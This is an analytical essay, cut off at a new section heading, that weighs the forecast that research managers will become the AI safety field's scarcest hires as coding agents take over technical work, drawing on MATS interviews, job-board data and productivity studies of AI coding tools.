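# Will management skill become the bottleneck in AI safety research as AI takes over the coding?

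## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its technical part includes testing models for dangerous abilities, working out what happens inside them (interpretability) and designing safeguards that hold even when a model works against its users (AI control). The field also includes lawyers, policy analysts and campaigners, but this question mainly concerns the technical part.

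Most technical safety researchers work at big AI companies, independent organisations or universities. The big companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have safety teams with access to the newest models and a great deal of computing power. Independent organisations such as Redwood Research, METR and FAR.AI are mostly nonprofits with a few to a few dozen staff. University research groups study safety alongside other machine learning topics. Some governments also run institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

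MATS is a training programme in Berkeley and London that brings new people into these jobs. It pairs each participant, or fellow, with a mentor, an experienced researcher who sets and supervises the fellow's project. Each fellow also gets a research manager. The autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks, with an optional funded extension of six to twelve months. By the start of 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows, with more than 100 mentors. MATS counts 75 per cent of the people who took part before 2026 as now working in the field.

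Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS with Christian Smith, forecast in January 2026 that the field's scarcest people would soon be those who manage and support researchers, because AI systems were taking over the coding. Kidd talks to many employers, so his view of the job market deserves some weight. But he is not neutral, since MATS employs research managers and he puts himself, with a little hedging, in the group whose value he expects to rise.

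### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The forecast uses terms from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues, including Kidd. After 31 interviews with senior people in the field, they sorted people into three types according to what each type adds to a research team.

A Connector links theory to experiment and starts new lines of research. The examples yams and colleagues gave were Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, did much to establish AI control as a subject. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he once asked Shlegeris how he would produce more people like himself. Shlegeris suggested textbooks on game theory, along with evolutionary biology, history and psychology.

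An Iterator advances an existing line of research through many experiments. Ethan Perez is the central example, and Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks are others. Haimes wondered whether the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers, but Kidd disagreed. An Iterator in his sense does more than program. An Iterator has research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions, scope projects and judge which results matter, and uses it within a framework that somebody else built. Kidd did this in his own doctorate, where he took established theory in quantum physics and looked for new hypotheses to test within it. The distinction matters for the forecast because a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input, can take over part of an Iterator's job without taking over the rest.

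An Amplifier has some technical knowledge but is most valuable for making other people more productive. According to yams and colleagues, Amplifiers staff most of the organisations that build up the field, including their own employer, MATS, and a good one can serve as "lieutenant to someone with stronger research taste". They named no individuals, but Kidd gave Haimes the example of Claire Short, a former MATS fellow who became a research manager there and also founded Athena, a mentorship programme for women.

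The types are rough. People's skills converge as they gain experience, and Kidd considers Turner, one of the example Connectors, an excellent Iterator too.

### Managers of people, research and programs

"Amplifier" covers several jobs, and a shortage in one of them need not mean a shortage in the others.

A people manager is responsible for the staff who report to them. They agree goals with their staff, give feedback, hire, and sometimes dismiss people. The job exists in every industry and doesn't require any particular knowledge of research, although such knowledge helps in a research team.

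A research manager keeps researchers and their projects on course without setting the research direction. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, lists typical duties. The manager talks to fellows and mentors about what a project needs, checks that there is a realistic plan for finishing it, comments on drafts, runs meetings and advises fellows on careers. MATS asks for two to five years' experience in some mixture of project management, people management, research, policy work and mentoring, and offers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley. Applicants need to know only the basic ideas of AI safety, though deep familiarity is desirable. Other employers use the title differently. Kidd has said that Google separates research managers from people managers, and he compared this to the split at MATS between mentors and research managers. By that comparison, a Google research manager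 is closer to a MATS mentor, who sets the research direction.

A technical program manager coordinates technical projects across people and teams, and understands the work but does not do most of it. Unlike a people manager, who is responsible for individuals, a technical program manager is responsible for projects. Anthropic's job advertisement *Technical Program Management, Alignment* describes someone who runs three or four special projects at a time. For an evaluation of a new model, the manager might agree on the goal with the researchers, find staff, coordinate contributors inside and outside the company, and deliver on a tight deadline. Another project might be managing outside collaborators and their contracts. The advertised pay is $210,000 to $290,000.

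Kidd considers this last job the closest match in the technology industry to what he means by an Amplifier. He describes Amplifiers as "plural, liminal and relational". They do many kinds of work; they stand between operations and research, able to read a technical paper but not spending their days studying the inside of a language model; and they measure their results by how other people benefit. He uses "operations" more narrowly, for the work of keeping an organisation running. The people who do that work at MATS have mostly done it before at other companies, whereas the research managers tend to come from academic research, data science, consulting or product management. He complained to Haimes that people in the field call everything except research "operations". The distinction matters because the two labour markets look different. MATS had recently hired only 2 to 3 per cent of its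 applicants for operations posts, so there can be many operations candidates and still a shortage of Amplifiers.

The boundary is less firm than Kidd suggests. He told Haimes that a technical program manager on a software team who cannot code is "gonna have a bad time". Yet at least one large employer, Anthropic, will hire from the operations side for a job with this title. It does not list coding among its requirements, welcomes five years of experience in operations or as a chief of staff, and treats experience working with researchers as a bonus.

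### What Kidd forecast

Kidd set out the forecast on 4 January 2026 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had read the 2024 scheme and wanted to know what had changed since, particularly given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Kidd answered that such tools were "going to erode away the minimum technical skills required to contribute". Kidd expected agents to take on more of the technical work, and management, networking and people skills to increasingly limit what the field could do. He said amplifiers were not yet the type most in demand across organisations of every size, but were "probably in the next year or two going to be the most in demand". Counted from the interview, that means between January 2027 and January 2028.

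He added two caveats. Iterators were still the people everyone most wanted to hire, and the timing depended on his own expectations about AI. AI might progress more slowly, or unevenly, with agents excellent at some research tasks and poor at others. He also expected that checking AI output and combining it into working pipelines would remain important. That work is at least partly technical, so this expectation is in slight tension with the main claim.

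Kidd's advice that Iterators build up their "management capabilities" and practise managing AI systems is ambiguous, because managing people and managing AI systems may take different skills. Directing a dozen agents requires the ability to give clear instructions and spot bad results, and a strong Iterator may already be able to do both. Those skills are not enough to help a discouraged junior researcher through a failed project. If the scarce skill turns out to be directing agents, Iterators can supply it themselves and nobody needs to hire more Amplifiers.

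Growth is a second complication. By Kidd's figures, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while FAR.AI and MATS were doubling. Organisations that grow this fast run short of managers even if coding doesn't change, and safety organisations were already looking for Amplifiers in 2024, before agents did much of their work. So a shortage of managers in 2026 does not by itself show that AI caused it. To support Kidd's mechanism, the shortage would have to worsen by more than growth explains, or appear in teams that have adopted agents but not expanded.

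Other statements support the claim, though few are independent of Kidd. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) after a conversation with him. It called research management "a substantial bottleneck" and expected the field to rely more on experienced managers who can coordinate "teams of humans and AIs". It added that other leaders in the field were telling it similar things. Later in 2026 MATS described high-impact organisations as "increasingly bottlenecked by management and scaling" and opened a track for founders, field-builders and general managers. Acting on this view took resources, so it counts for more than a remark on a podcast, but the view is still that of Kidd's own organisation.

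### The argument in four steps

Kidd spoke in conversation and left parts of his reasoning unsaid. Written out, it needs four steps:

1. Coding agents lower the minimum technical skill, that is, the least coding and machine-learning ability with which a person can usefully contribute to a research project.
2. Technical labour therefore becomes plentiful.
3. Coordinating, supervising and developing people does not get cheaper as fast.
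4. People who do this well are scarce and slow to produce.

The best evidence for the claim about minimum skill would be people with little programming experience using an agent to finish research tasks to a standard that competent researchers accept. Faster work by people who already code well is not enough, because it doesn't change the minimum. If novices with agents produce plausible code that someone senior has to throw away, the minimum has risen, a possibility MATS suggested after its interviews in late 2025. Kidd mentioned that some companies now let candidates use AI in coding interviews. This could be evidence for or against the claim, because an employer that allows AI can also set harder problems.

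Technical labour could become plentiful even if the minimum skill rises. A few excellent engineers might each do the work of ten, giving the field all the code it needed from fewer qualified people. Signs of plentiful labour would be a shorter time from idea to result, a shrinking backlog of experiments, and employers who stop advertising for people to run them. But demand could keep labour scarce. Kidd told Haimes that the people running labs have an overabundance of ideas and too few people to carry them out. With a backlog like that, employers might keep hiring Iterators at the same rate even if each researcher's output doubled, or hire faster because each salary would buy more research. Computing power could also run short before labour stops being scarce.

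AI may well save managers time, but the argument requires that it save researchers more. It would be supported by evidence that managers spend as many hours on each researcher as they used to, while plans, drafts and results pile up awaiting review. Evidence against it would be agents taking over scheduling, progress tracking and the first reading of drafts, or a wider span of control (the number of people who report to one manager) with no loss in the quality of the work. A possible problem for Kidd is that the need for managers depends heavily on the number of people and much less on the number of experiments. If one researcher with agents replaces a team of five, there is no longer a team to coordinate.

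Kidd's figures on span of control are hard to interpret. He reported that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people under them, and that one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. He took this as a sign that the companies badly need recruits who can soon become managers. It might equally show that well-funded teams have found they can work with few managers.

Kidd thinks Amplifiers are scarce because an employer is "trying to hit two bullseyes": skill with people and enough research experience. No established programme trained Amplifiers when he spoke, and he thinks technical skill is the harder of the two to learn on the job. Posts that stay open for many months despite good pay would support his view, especially if capable managers from other industries tried the work and failed. Outsiders doing well after a few months would be evidence against it. In 2024, yams and colleagues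 themselves wrote that the general workforce had a good supply of Amplifiers, which also counts against his view.

The first and last steps are also in tension. On this account, Amplifiers are rare because they need both technical knowledge and skill with people. But if agents lower the technical skill needed to contribute, they should lower it for managers too, and a good manager from a hospital or an engineering firm would then need only skill with people. Kidd could reply that Amplifiers need technical knowledge that agents do not supply, such as knowing when a research plan is unrealistic. That is reasonable, but it makes the Amplifier's scarce quality rather similar to research taste.

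### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People who discuss hiring in AI safety use "bottleneck" for at least three things: a role that is hard to fill, a role where one more person would add the most to total output, and a role that an organisation must fill before it can grow. A role can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others.

A hypothetical nonprofit has twelve researchers who finish ten projects a year. Its two research managers can each supervise six researchers, so neither can take on more. The organisation is considering three hires.

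| Possible hire | Months to fill the post | Projects finished per year, with the same twelve researchers | Researchers it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior security engineer | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Research lead | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| Research manager | 3 | 12 | 18 |

The security engineer is the hardest to hire and adds the least. The research lead adds the most as a single hire, because she steers the existing staff away from unproductive questions. The nonprofit can't grow without a third research manager, because the two it has could not look after a thirteenth researcher. If it hired that manager and six more researchers, and kept its old rate of ten projects a year for every twelve researchers, output would rise to fifteen projects a year. That is one more than with the research lead, but the nonprofit would pay seven new salaries instead of one. Whether the manager or the lead is the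 bottleneck therefore depends on whether the money and the six recruits are available.

Kidd's argument needs the marginal sense of "bottleneck", or the growth sense in a field with money to spend. Much of the evidence is about how hard it is to hire. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cited two surveys in which organisations named senior management and operations as the posts they most struggled to fill. It later described those surveys as having identified the most important bottleneck to growth. Both may be true, but difficulty filling a post doesn't by itself show that the post is the main limit on growth. The posts also included chief operating officer, chief of staff, head of operations, and senior manager of people or programmes, which only partly overlap with Kidd's Amplifiers.

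Kidd's phrase "most in demand" could refer to the number of vacancies or to how much a team needs the hire. A new team might want six Iterators and one Amplifier and still regard the Amplifier as the hire it cannot do without. Kidd would then look wrong on a count of job advertisements but right on the team's own ranking.

Something other than management may be the scarcest input. One possibility is research taste. When experiments are easy to run, the hard part may be choosing which ones to do, and most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Another is senior engineering skill, because somebody has to notice when an agent's code works today but will break next month. A third is mentors' time. Kidd himself told Haimes that mentorship is still the main bottleneck in AI safety, and he regards mentors and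 research leads as a different sort of person from the typical Amplifier. AI may also take over coordination as it is taking over coding, in which case the field would need fewer managers as well as fewer programmers.

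## What safety organisations said they needed in 2024 and 2025

MATS interviewed employers about their hiring needs twice, in early 2024 and in late 2025. Coding agents spread through the field between the two rounds, so comparing them gives a rough test of Kidd's forecast.

### The 2024 interviews

yams and colleagues held their 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. They spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts, for between 30 minutes and two hours each, and promised them all anonymity. They had set out to check a common claim that the field's main bottleneck was research leadership, and concluded that it was partly true. It applied mostly to medium-sized organisations whose leaders had too much to do, and even there skill with people often mattered more than deep insight into research.

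The type of recruit that employers most wanted depended on the size and kind of organisation.

| Organisation | Most wanted | Next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team at a large AI company | Iterators | Amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisation with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founders already supply ideas and management |
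| Technical organisation with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | More people and projects than the leaders can manage |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer work on existing lines of research |

Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea, so a second Connector had little to add. University groups also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the companies and small nonprofits did.

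Organisations began to need Amplifiers as they approached 20 staff. They wanted Amplifiers to manage staff, projects and research, and did not need them to have an Iterator's speed or a Connector's vision. Several employers had hoped to find an Amplifier who also had strong research taste. They noticed that people with strong taste and vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they chose the better collaborators. This supports Kidd's view that management is a scarce skill in its own right, but these employers could make that choice because their leaders already had research taste.

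One team at a large company did not fit the ranking. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented under the report that the team considered managers its most important hire and expected its growth to be "bottlenecked on management capacity". The job was hard to fill because it required experience in research or engineering, skill in managing people and projects, and enthusiasm for the team's research. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team had 17 people in April 2024, had hired ten during 2023 and planned to keep growing. That is close to the size at which independent organisations started to want Amplifiers, which suggests that team size matters more than employer size. The same commenter thought the report undervalued research engineers, and said a recent paper from the team would have been impossible without them.

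One of the report's writers replied that the two accounts were compatible. Many interviewees had wanted about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Such an employer needs far more Iterators but cannot use them without the Amplifiers. The writer estimated that a manager allows a team to take on five to ten more Iterators and is responsible for about half of the team's output, and is therefore worth 2.5 to 5 ordinary employees.

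That estimate assumes that the team could not have hired the Iterators without the new manager. If an existing manager could take on three more people, or a researcher could move into management, the new manager is worth much less. The writer acknowledged that many organisations promote managers from within. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field gives too little credit to people who build organisations. A commenter on that post thought it easy to overestimate how much one person multiplies the work of others, because the others may drift towards easier but useless problems.

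### The shortage of senior supervisors

John Teichman of MATS conducted the 23 interviews of the second round in the last quarter of 2025 and wrote the report. Kidd gave guidance and editorial help. Most interviewees were founders, hiring managers or leaders of teams and programmes, and this time some interviewees came from policy organisations.

Teichman's main finding was a shortage of senior people who can supervise and mentor others. Organisations often had money and plenty of talented junior applicants, but each senior researcher could look after only a few juniors before the mentoring got worse. So employers turned down promising people who would need training, and looked for experienced researchers who could set their own direction and work almost unsupervised. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but could not hire because of internal rules on headcount.

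A bad hire does more harm when supervision is scarce, so employers relied heavily on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. Some told Teichman that even a three-month fellowship was often too short for them to tell whether a fellow could work independently or only did well under close supervision.

Kidd described the same constraint to The Cognitive Revolution. He said that once an organisation reaches a certain size, its main questions about a recruit are whether they are good enough to justify the extra management and whether they can do some of the managing themselves.

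All this confirms that supervision is scarce, but the supervisor Teichman describes is a senior researcher. In MATS's division of labour that person is a mentor, and most Amplifiers can't do a mentor's job. A research manager can save a mentor enough time to take on more juniors. Research managers are therefore useful where mentors are scarce, but that doesn't make them the scarcest people.

Discussions of hiring often merge the two roles. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's publications on hiring, gives research managers as an example of senior researchers who could mentor juniors. But Zurek also says they are especially hard to find and need not be great researchers themselves. If that is right, hiring more research managers would only partly relieve the shortage that Teichman found.

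Technical employers still wanted Iterators most in late 2025. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing, which Teichman attributed to the field's growth. The new Amplifiers would support researchers, run projects across several organisations and turn technical work into action, especially in government and policy. Teichman used automation to explain why Connectors were becoming more valuable. MATS's interviews therefore link AI mainly to a need for people with new ideas, and link the need for managers to the field's growth.

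### Why automation might raise the bar

Kidd's argument starts from the claim that coding agents lower the minimum technical skill required. Teichman's interviewees gave him reasons to expect agents to raise it. Some teams at the leading AI companies said that their way of working had completely changed in three years, and they were moving towards agents that build whole features alone. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did, because they noticed an agent's bad design decisions and told it what to fix. Juniors often accepted the code as it came and built on it until someone had to rewrite all of it.

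Teichman concluded that automation may make good engineering judgement more valuable. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical tasks and more people with research taste, strategic judgement, interpersonal skills and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments.

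That list includes skill with people, so the interviewees partly agreed with Kidd. But they also listed research taste and strategic judgement, and Teichman did not rank the items. Elsewhere he called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

Much of the safety work at the large companies also requires more engineering skill than a beginner with an agent is likely to have. Teichman separates the teams that explore new safety ideas from those that build the ideas into products. A product team might have to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. This product work usually requires years of software experience, and the companies fill most of these jobs with engineers they already employ.

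Kidd and Teichman may both be right, because they are talking about different thresholds. An agent might help someone who barely codes finish a small experiment, which would lower the minimum skill needed to contribute. An employer might still not hire that person if a senior engineer has to check everything the agent writes. If senior time is scarce, a junior who produces twice as much unreliable code makes the shortage worse. That would support Kidd's third step, that the labour needed for supervision falls more slowly than the labour needed for technical work. But the supervisor in demand would be an excellent engineer, and most Amplifiers are not. Interviews can't settle how large the gap between novices and experts is.

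A commenter asked whether the 2024 findings had held up, and worried that the predicted jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers might never appear. Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but his impression was that the three types were still useful and the emphasis was shifting. He said the companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace their skills within a few years. They were now looking for people who combined Connector and Iterator skills, or at least for Iterators with exceptional research taste. He added that many governance jobs roughly fit the Amplifier description but need something more specific, such as knowing how to put an idea into practice inside a government.

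He judged the earlier predictions "directionally correct, but subject to change". That seems generous, because the interviewees in 2024 disagreed about future needs, so there was no clear forecast to confirm. Few employers wanted Connectors then, but by late 2025 most technical organisations expected to value them more. If the field's needs can change that much in under two years, a forecast of which type will be scarcest in 2027 deserves only modest confidence.

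### How far to trust the interviews

The interviewees were anonymous, which probably made them more candid, but MATS did not publish how many came from each type of organisation in either round. With 31 people spread over large companies, small nonprofits, universities and funders, some of the 2024 rankings may reflect only a few people's opinions. Teichman described his work as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and his "majority" of technical organisations could be a small number. Some of the difference between the two rounds may also be because MATS spoke to different people.

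Both rounds collected little data on governance. yams and colleagues had too little to include governance organisations in their rankings. Teichman saw a particular need for Amplifiers in governance and policy, but he held fewer interviews there than on the technical side, so his evidence for that need is weaker.

Interviews with existing employers also miss some of the value of Connectors. A commenter on the 2024 report compared asking employers about Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A founder with a research plan hires people to carry it out and has little use for someone with a rival plan, even if that plan would benefit the field. The writers replied that they had deliberately said little about the needs of organisations that did not exist yet.

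MATS also has an interest in the answers, since a shortage of researchers or research managers makes its work look more valuable. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd acknowledged a conflict of interest as someone who builds up the field. This is a reason to discount the findings that suit MATS, but some findings do not. Teichman had little reason to exaggerate when he reported that employers expect AI to replace much of what Iterators do, since MATS mostly trains Iterators.

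Two other organisations have asked employers similar questions. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders for its *Survey results* (2025), and they found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The difficulty of hiring chiefs of staff fits Kidd's view that people who can build an organisation are scarce. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, talked to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They struggled most to find people who care about AI risk and can own and lead a piece of work without much help, such as leads in engineering, research, communications and policy. So MATS is not the only source to report a shortage of experienced people, but neither of these two sources singles out research management.

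The evidence looks stronger than it is because sources repeat the same findings. Zurek warned that most of her review relied heavily on Kidd and MATS, and Kidd was among the people who commented on her draft. Kidd's statement to Into AI Safety that Amplifiers are the main hiring need at organisations with 10 to 30 staff repeats the 2024 finding, so it should not count as a second observation.

### How many managers growth alone requires

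Organisations with 10 to 30 staff already wanted Amplifiers most in early 2024, so automation can't have created that demand. Kidd forecasts that Amplifiers will become the most wanted type at organisations of every size, and AI is needed to explain only that spread.

Growth could explain some of that too. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 70 technical organisations, of which 44 had fewer than ten staff. Others, such as Apollo Research (founded in 2023, with 19 people) and Transluce (founded in 2024, with 15), were young and close to the size at which the need for Amplifiers appeared in 2024. If such organisations keep growing, they will start looking for managers whether or not they use coding agents.

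The field as a whole grew more slowly than the teams Kidd mentions, such as Anthropic's alignment science team, which he said was tripling each year. By the same analysis, technical staff increased by 21 per cent a year, to about 620 in 2025. The counts are estimates from organisations' websites, and one commenter pointed out that they leave out academics who work on safety without calling it that. Still, Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* puts the growth in working safety researchers at a similar 25 per cent a year.

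Job advertisements give a rough idea of how many managers the field tries to hire. Weronika Zurek (2026) analysed 3,654 postings on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board had tagged 43 per cent of them as needing research skills and 14 per cent as needing management. Only 148 postings, or 4 per cent, had both tags. These made up about one in eleven of the research postings, roughly what one would expect if teams hired one research-trained manager for every ten researchers. The figures combine all three years, so they can't show whether the share is rising. They also miss internal promotions and unadvertised jobs, and Zurek expected senior posts to be underrepresented.

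A hypothetical team of 30 researchers with three managers, each responsible for ten people, illustrates the effect of growth. The table shows how many managers it would have to add within a year. The tripling and the span of 18 come from Kidd's figures for Anthropic, and the assumptions about agents in the last two rows are invented.

| What happens during the year | Researchers at the end | People per manager | Managers needed | Managers to add |
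|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team grows at the field's average rate | 36 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Team doubles | 60 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Team triples | 90 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Team triples and managers take on more people | 90 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Agents double each researcher's output, so the team hires fewer people | 45 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Team triples and agents double the checking per researcher | 90 | 5 | 18 | 15 |

Even without AI, a team that triples in a year needs six new managers. If it promotes all six from within, it takes one in five of its original researchers away from research, compared with one in thirty for a team growing at the average rate. If the team triples again the next year, to 270 researchers, it needs 18 more managers, and two-thirds of the people it could promote joined within the past year. This would explain why fast-growing employers tell Kidd they want recruits who can soon manage others.

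The team could also have each manager supervise 18 people. It would then need only two new managers, but a manager who meets each person for an hour a week would spend 18 hours on those meetings instead of ten. Another option is to make the job easier to fill. One of the writers of the 2024 report predicted that Anthropic would do this if the shortage of managers became severe, and said that Google DeepMind already had, by separating people managers from research leads. More people can fill the people manager's role because it does not require setting research direction.

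Agents could raise or lower the number of managers needed. If they double each researcher's output, 45 people can do the work of 90, and the team needs four fewer managers than it would without agents. But employers with a long backlog of experiments may hire all 60 recruits anyway, which would leave the need for managers unchanged. Kidd's mechanism requires something like the last row, where each researcher produces so much more that a manager can keep up with only five people. Teichman's account of senior engineers correcting agents' code gives some support to this, but it also suggests that engineers would do much of the extra checking, so a team could hire more senior engineers without adding managers.

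## How much coding agents speed up technical work

Kidd expects technical labour to become plentiful. Whether it does depends partly on how much agents speed up the work. People who use agents have reported large speedups since 2025. Controlled measurements found a slowdown at first, and then smaller speedups than users reported. Both estimates have risen since then, but they are still far apart.

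### What Anthropic's staff reported in 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code. On average, respondents used Claude in 59 per cent of their work and thought it made them 50 per cent more productive. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28 per cent of their work and that it had made them 20 per cent more productive. One in seven thought Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

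Most of the gain was extra output. People spent slightly less time on each kind of task, such as debugging, and produced considerably more. They estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude, or about a sixth of all their work, would not have happened without it. This extra work included data dashboards, documentation, tests and small repairs. Some of it was research, such as when one person ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem. But people had skipped many of these tasks before because they weren't worth the effort, so counting them at full value exaggerates the gain.

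More than half of the respondents could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept most design decisions for themselves. Some people spent much more time on a task when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up code they had not written and did not fully understand. Claude needed less steering in August 2025 than in February. In the average transcript, its longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

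Claude also answered questions that staff used to ask each other. One employee estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that juniors asked for help less often, but thought they were learning faster. About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their team worked together. These accounts cast some doubt on Kidd's third step, the claim that the time needed for supervision does not fall as fast as the time needed for technical work. If Claude can coach a junior through routine problems, it saves some of the senior staff's time that MATS's interviewees found scarce.

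Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* has several weaknesses. It asked for respondents' names, so it was not anonymous. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer, and few people can remember accurately how productive they were a year ago. The form also offered only five broad bands for the share of work done with AI a year earlier, so the 28 per cent is approximate. More objective evidence also suggests a speedup. The number of code changes each engineer merged per day rose by 67 per cent when the engineering department adopted Claude Code. But engineers who can make small repairs easily will make more of them, so this figure has the same problem as the survey's.

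### METR's randomised trials

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had already found that developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers, who picked 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

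The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers used models from early 2025 and worked on code they already knew very well. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between the speedup they believed they got and the measured result is still a good reason to be cautious about later surveys.

METR (2026) published results in February from a second trial that began in August 2025. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. With AI, returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). These estimates mean the two groups worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI as without it, but both intervals include no effect.

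METR called these results unreliable because the developers who gained most from AI tended to avoid the trial. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks where METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away. Time had also become harder to measure, because developers who work on something else while an agent runs cannot easily say how long the agent's task took.

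METR therefore thought its estimates were probably a lower bound. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is only weak evidence that the real gain was larger, because the developers in the first trial also liked tools that were slowing them down.

### What researchers reported in 2026

METR (2026) next surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, between February and April 2026. It asked them separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might build a dashboard ten times faster with AI, but that adds little value if the project hardly needed one.

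The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. When METR used the same wording for three dates, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may be unusual. METR also looked more closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

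In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, as with no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, called this estimate plausible but probably somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the figure much lower; in Redwood's view, well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question believed the speed-up of labour was closer to 1.5 times. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

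The amount of code rose even more than the estimated speedups. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and in May Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of it. Anthropic said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

### The pace of a whole company

The most recent outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes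 other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one of the company's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

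If a company's progress doubles, each researcher's productivity must have more than doubled, because researchers are only one input. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If better methods alone explain the doubling, they must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as effective. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers who move faster use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

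Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI explains less of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that this extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The model treats progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. AI would therefore have to make labour 3.5 times as effective to double progress by itself, but only twice as effective if the company also doubled its computing power for experiments.

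METR's finding is compatible with a gain of about twofold to tenfold per researcher at Anthropic. Even a twofold gain is far more than METR found in its trials. A safety nonprofit would probably gain less, since it uses released models and has much less money to run them. Nobody has measured the pace of safety research itself, and no benchmark tracks the field's progress.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year. METR might have noticed if a shortage of managers were about to hold Anthropic back. This is only weak evidence against Kidd, because the assessment was about improving models and because, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

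### Why a project speeds up less than its coding

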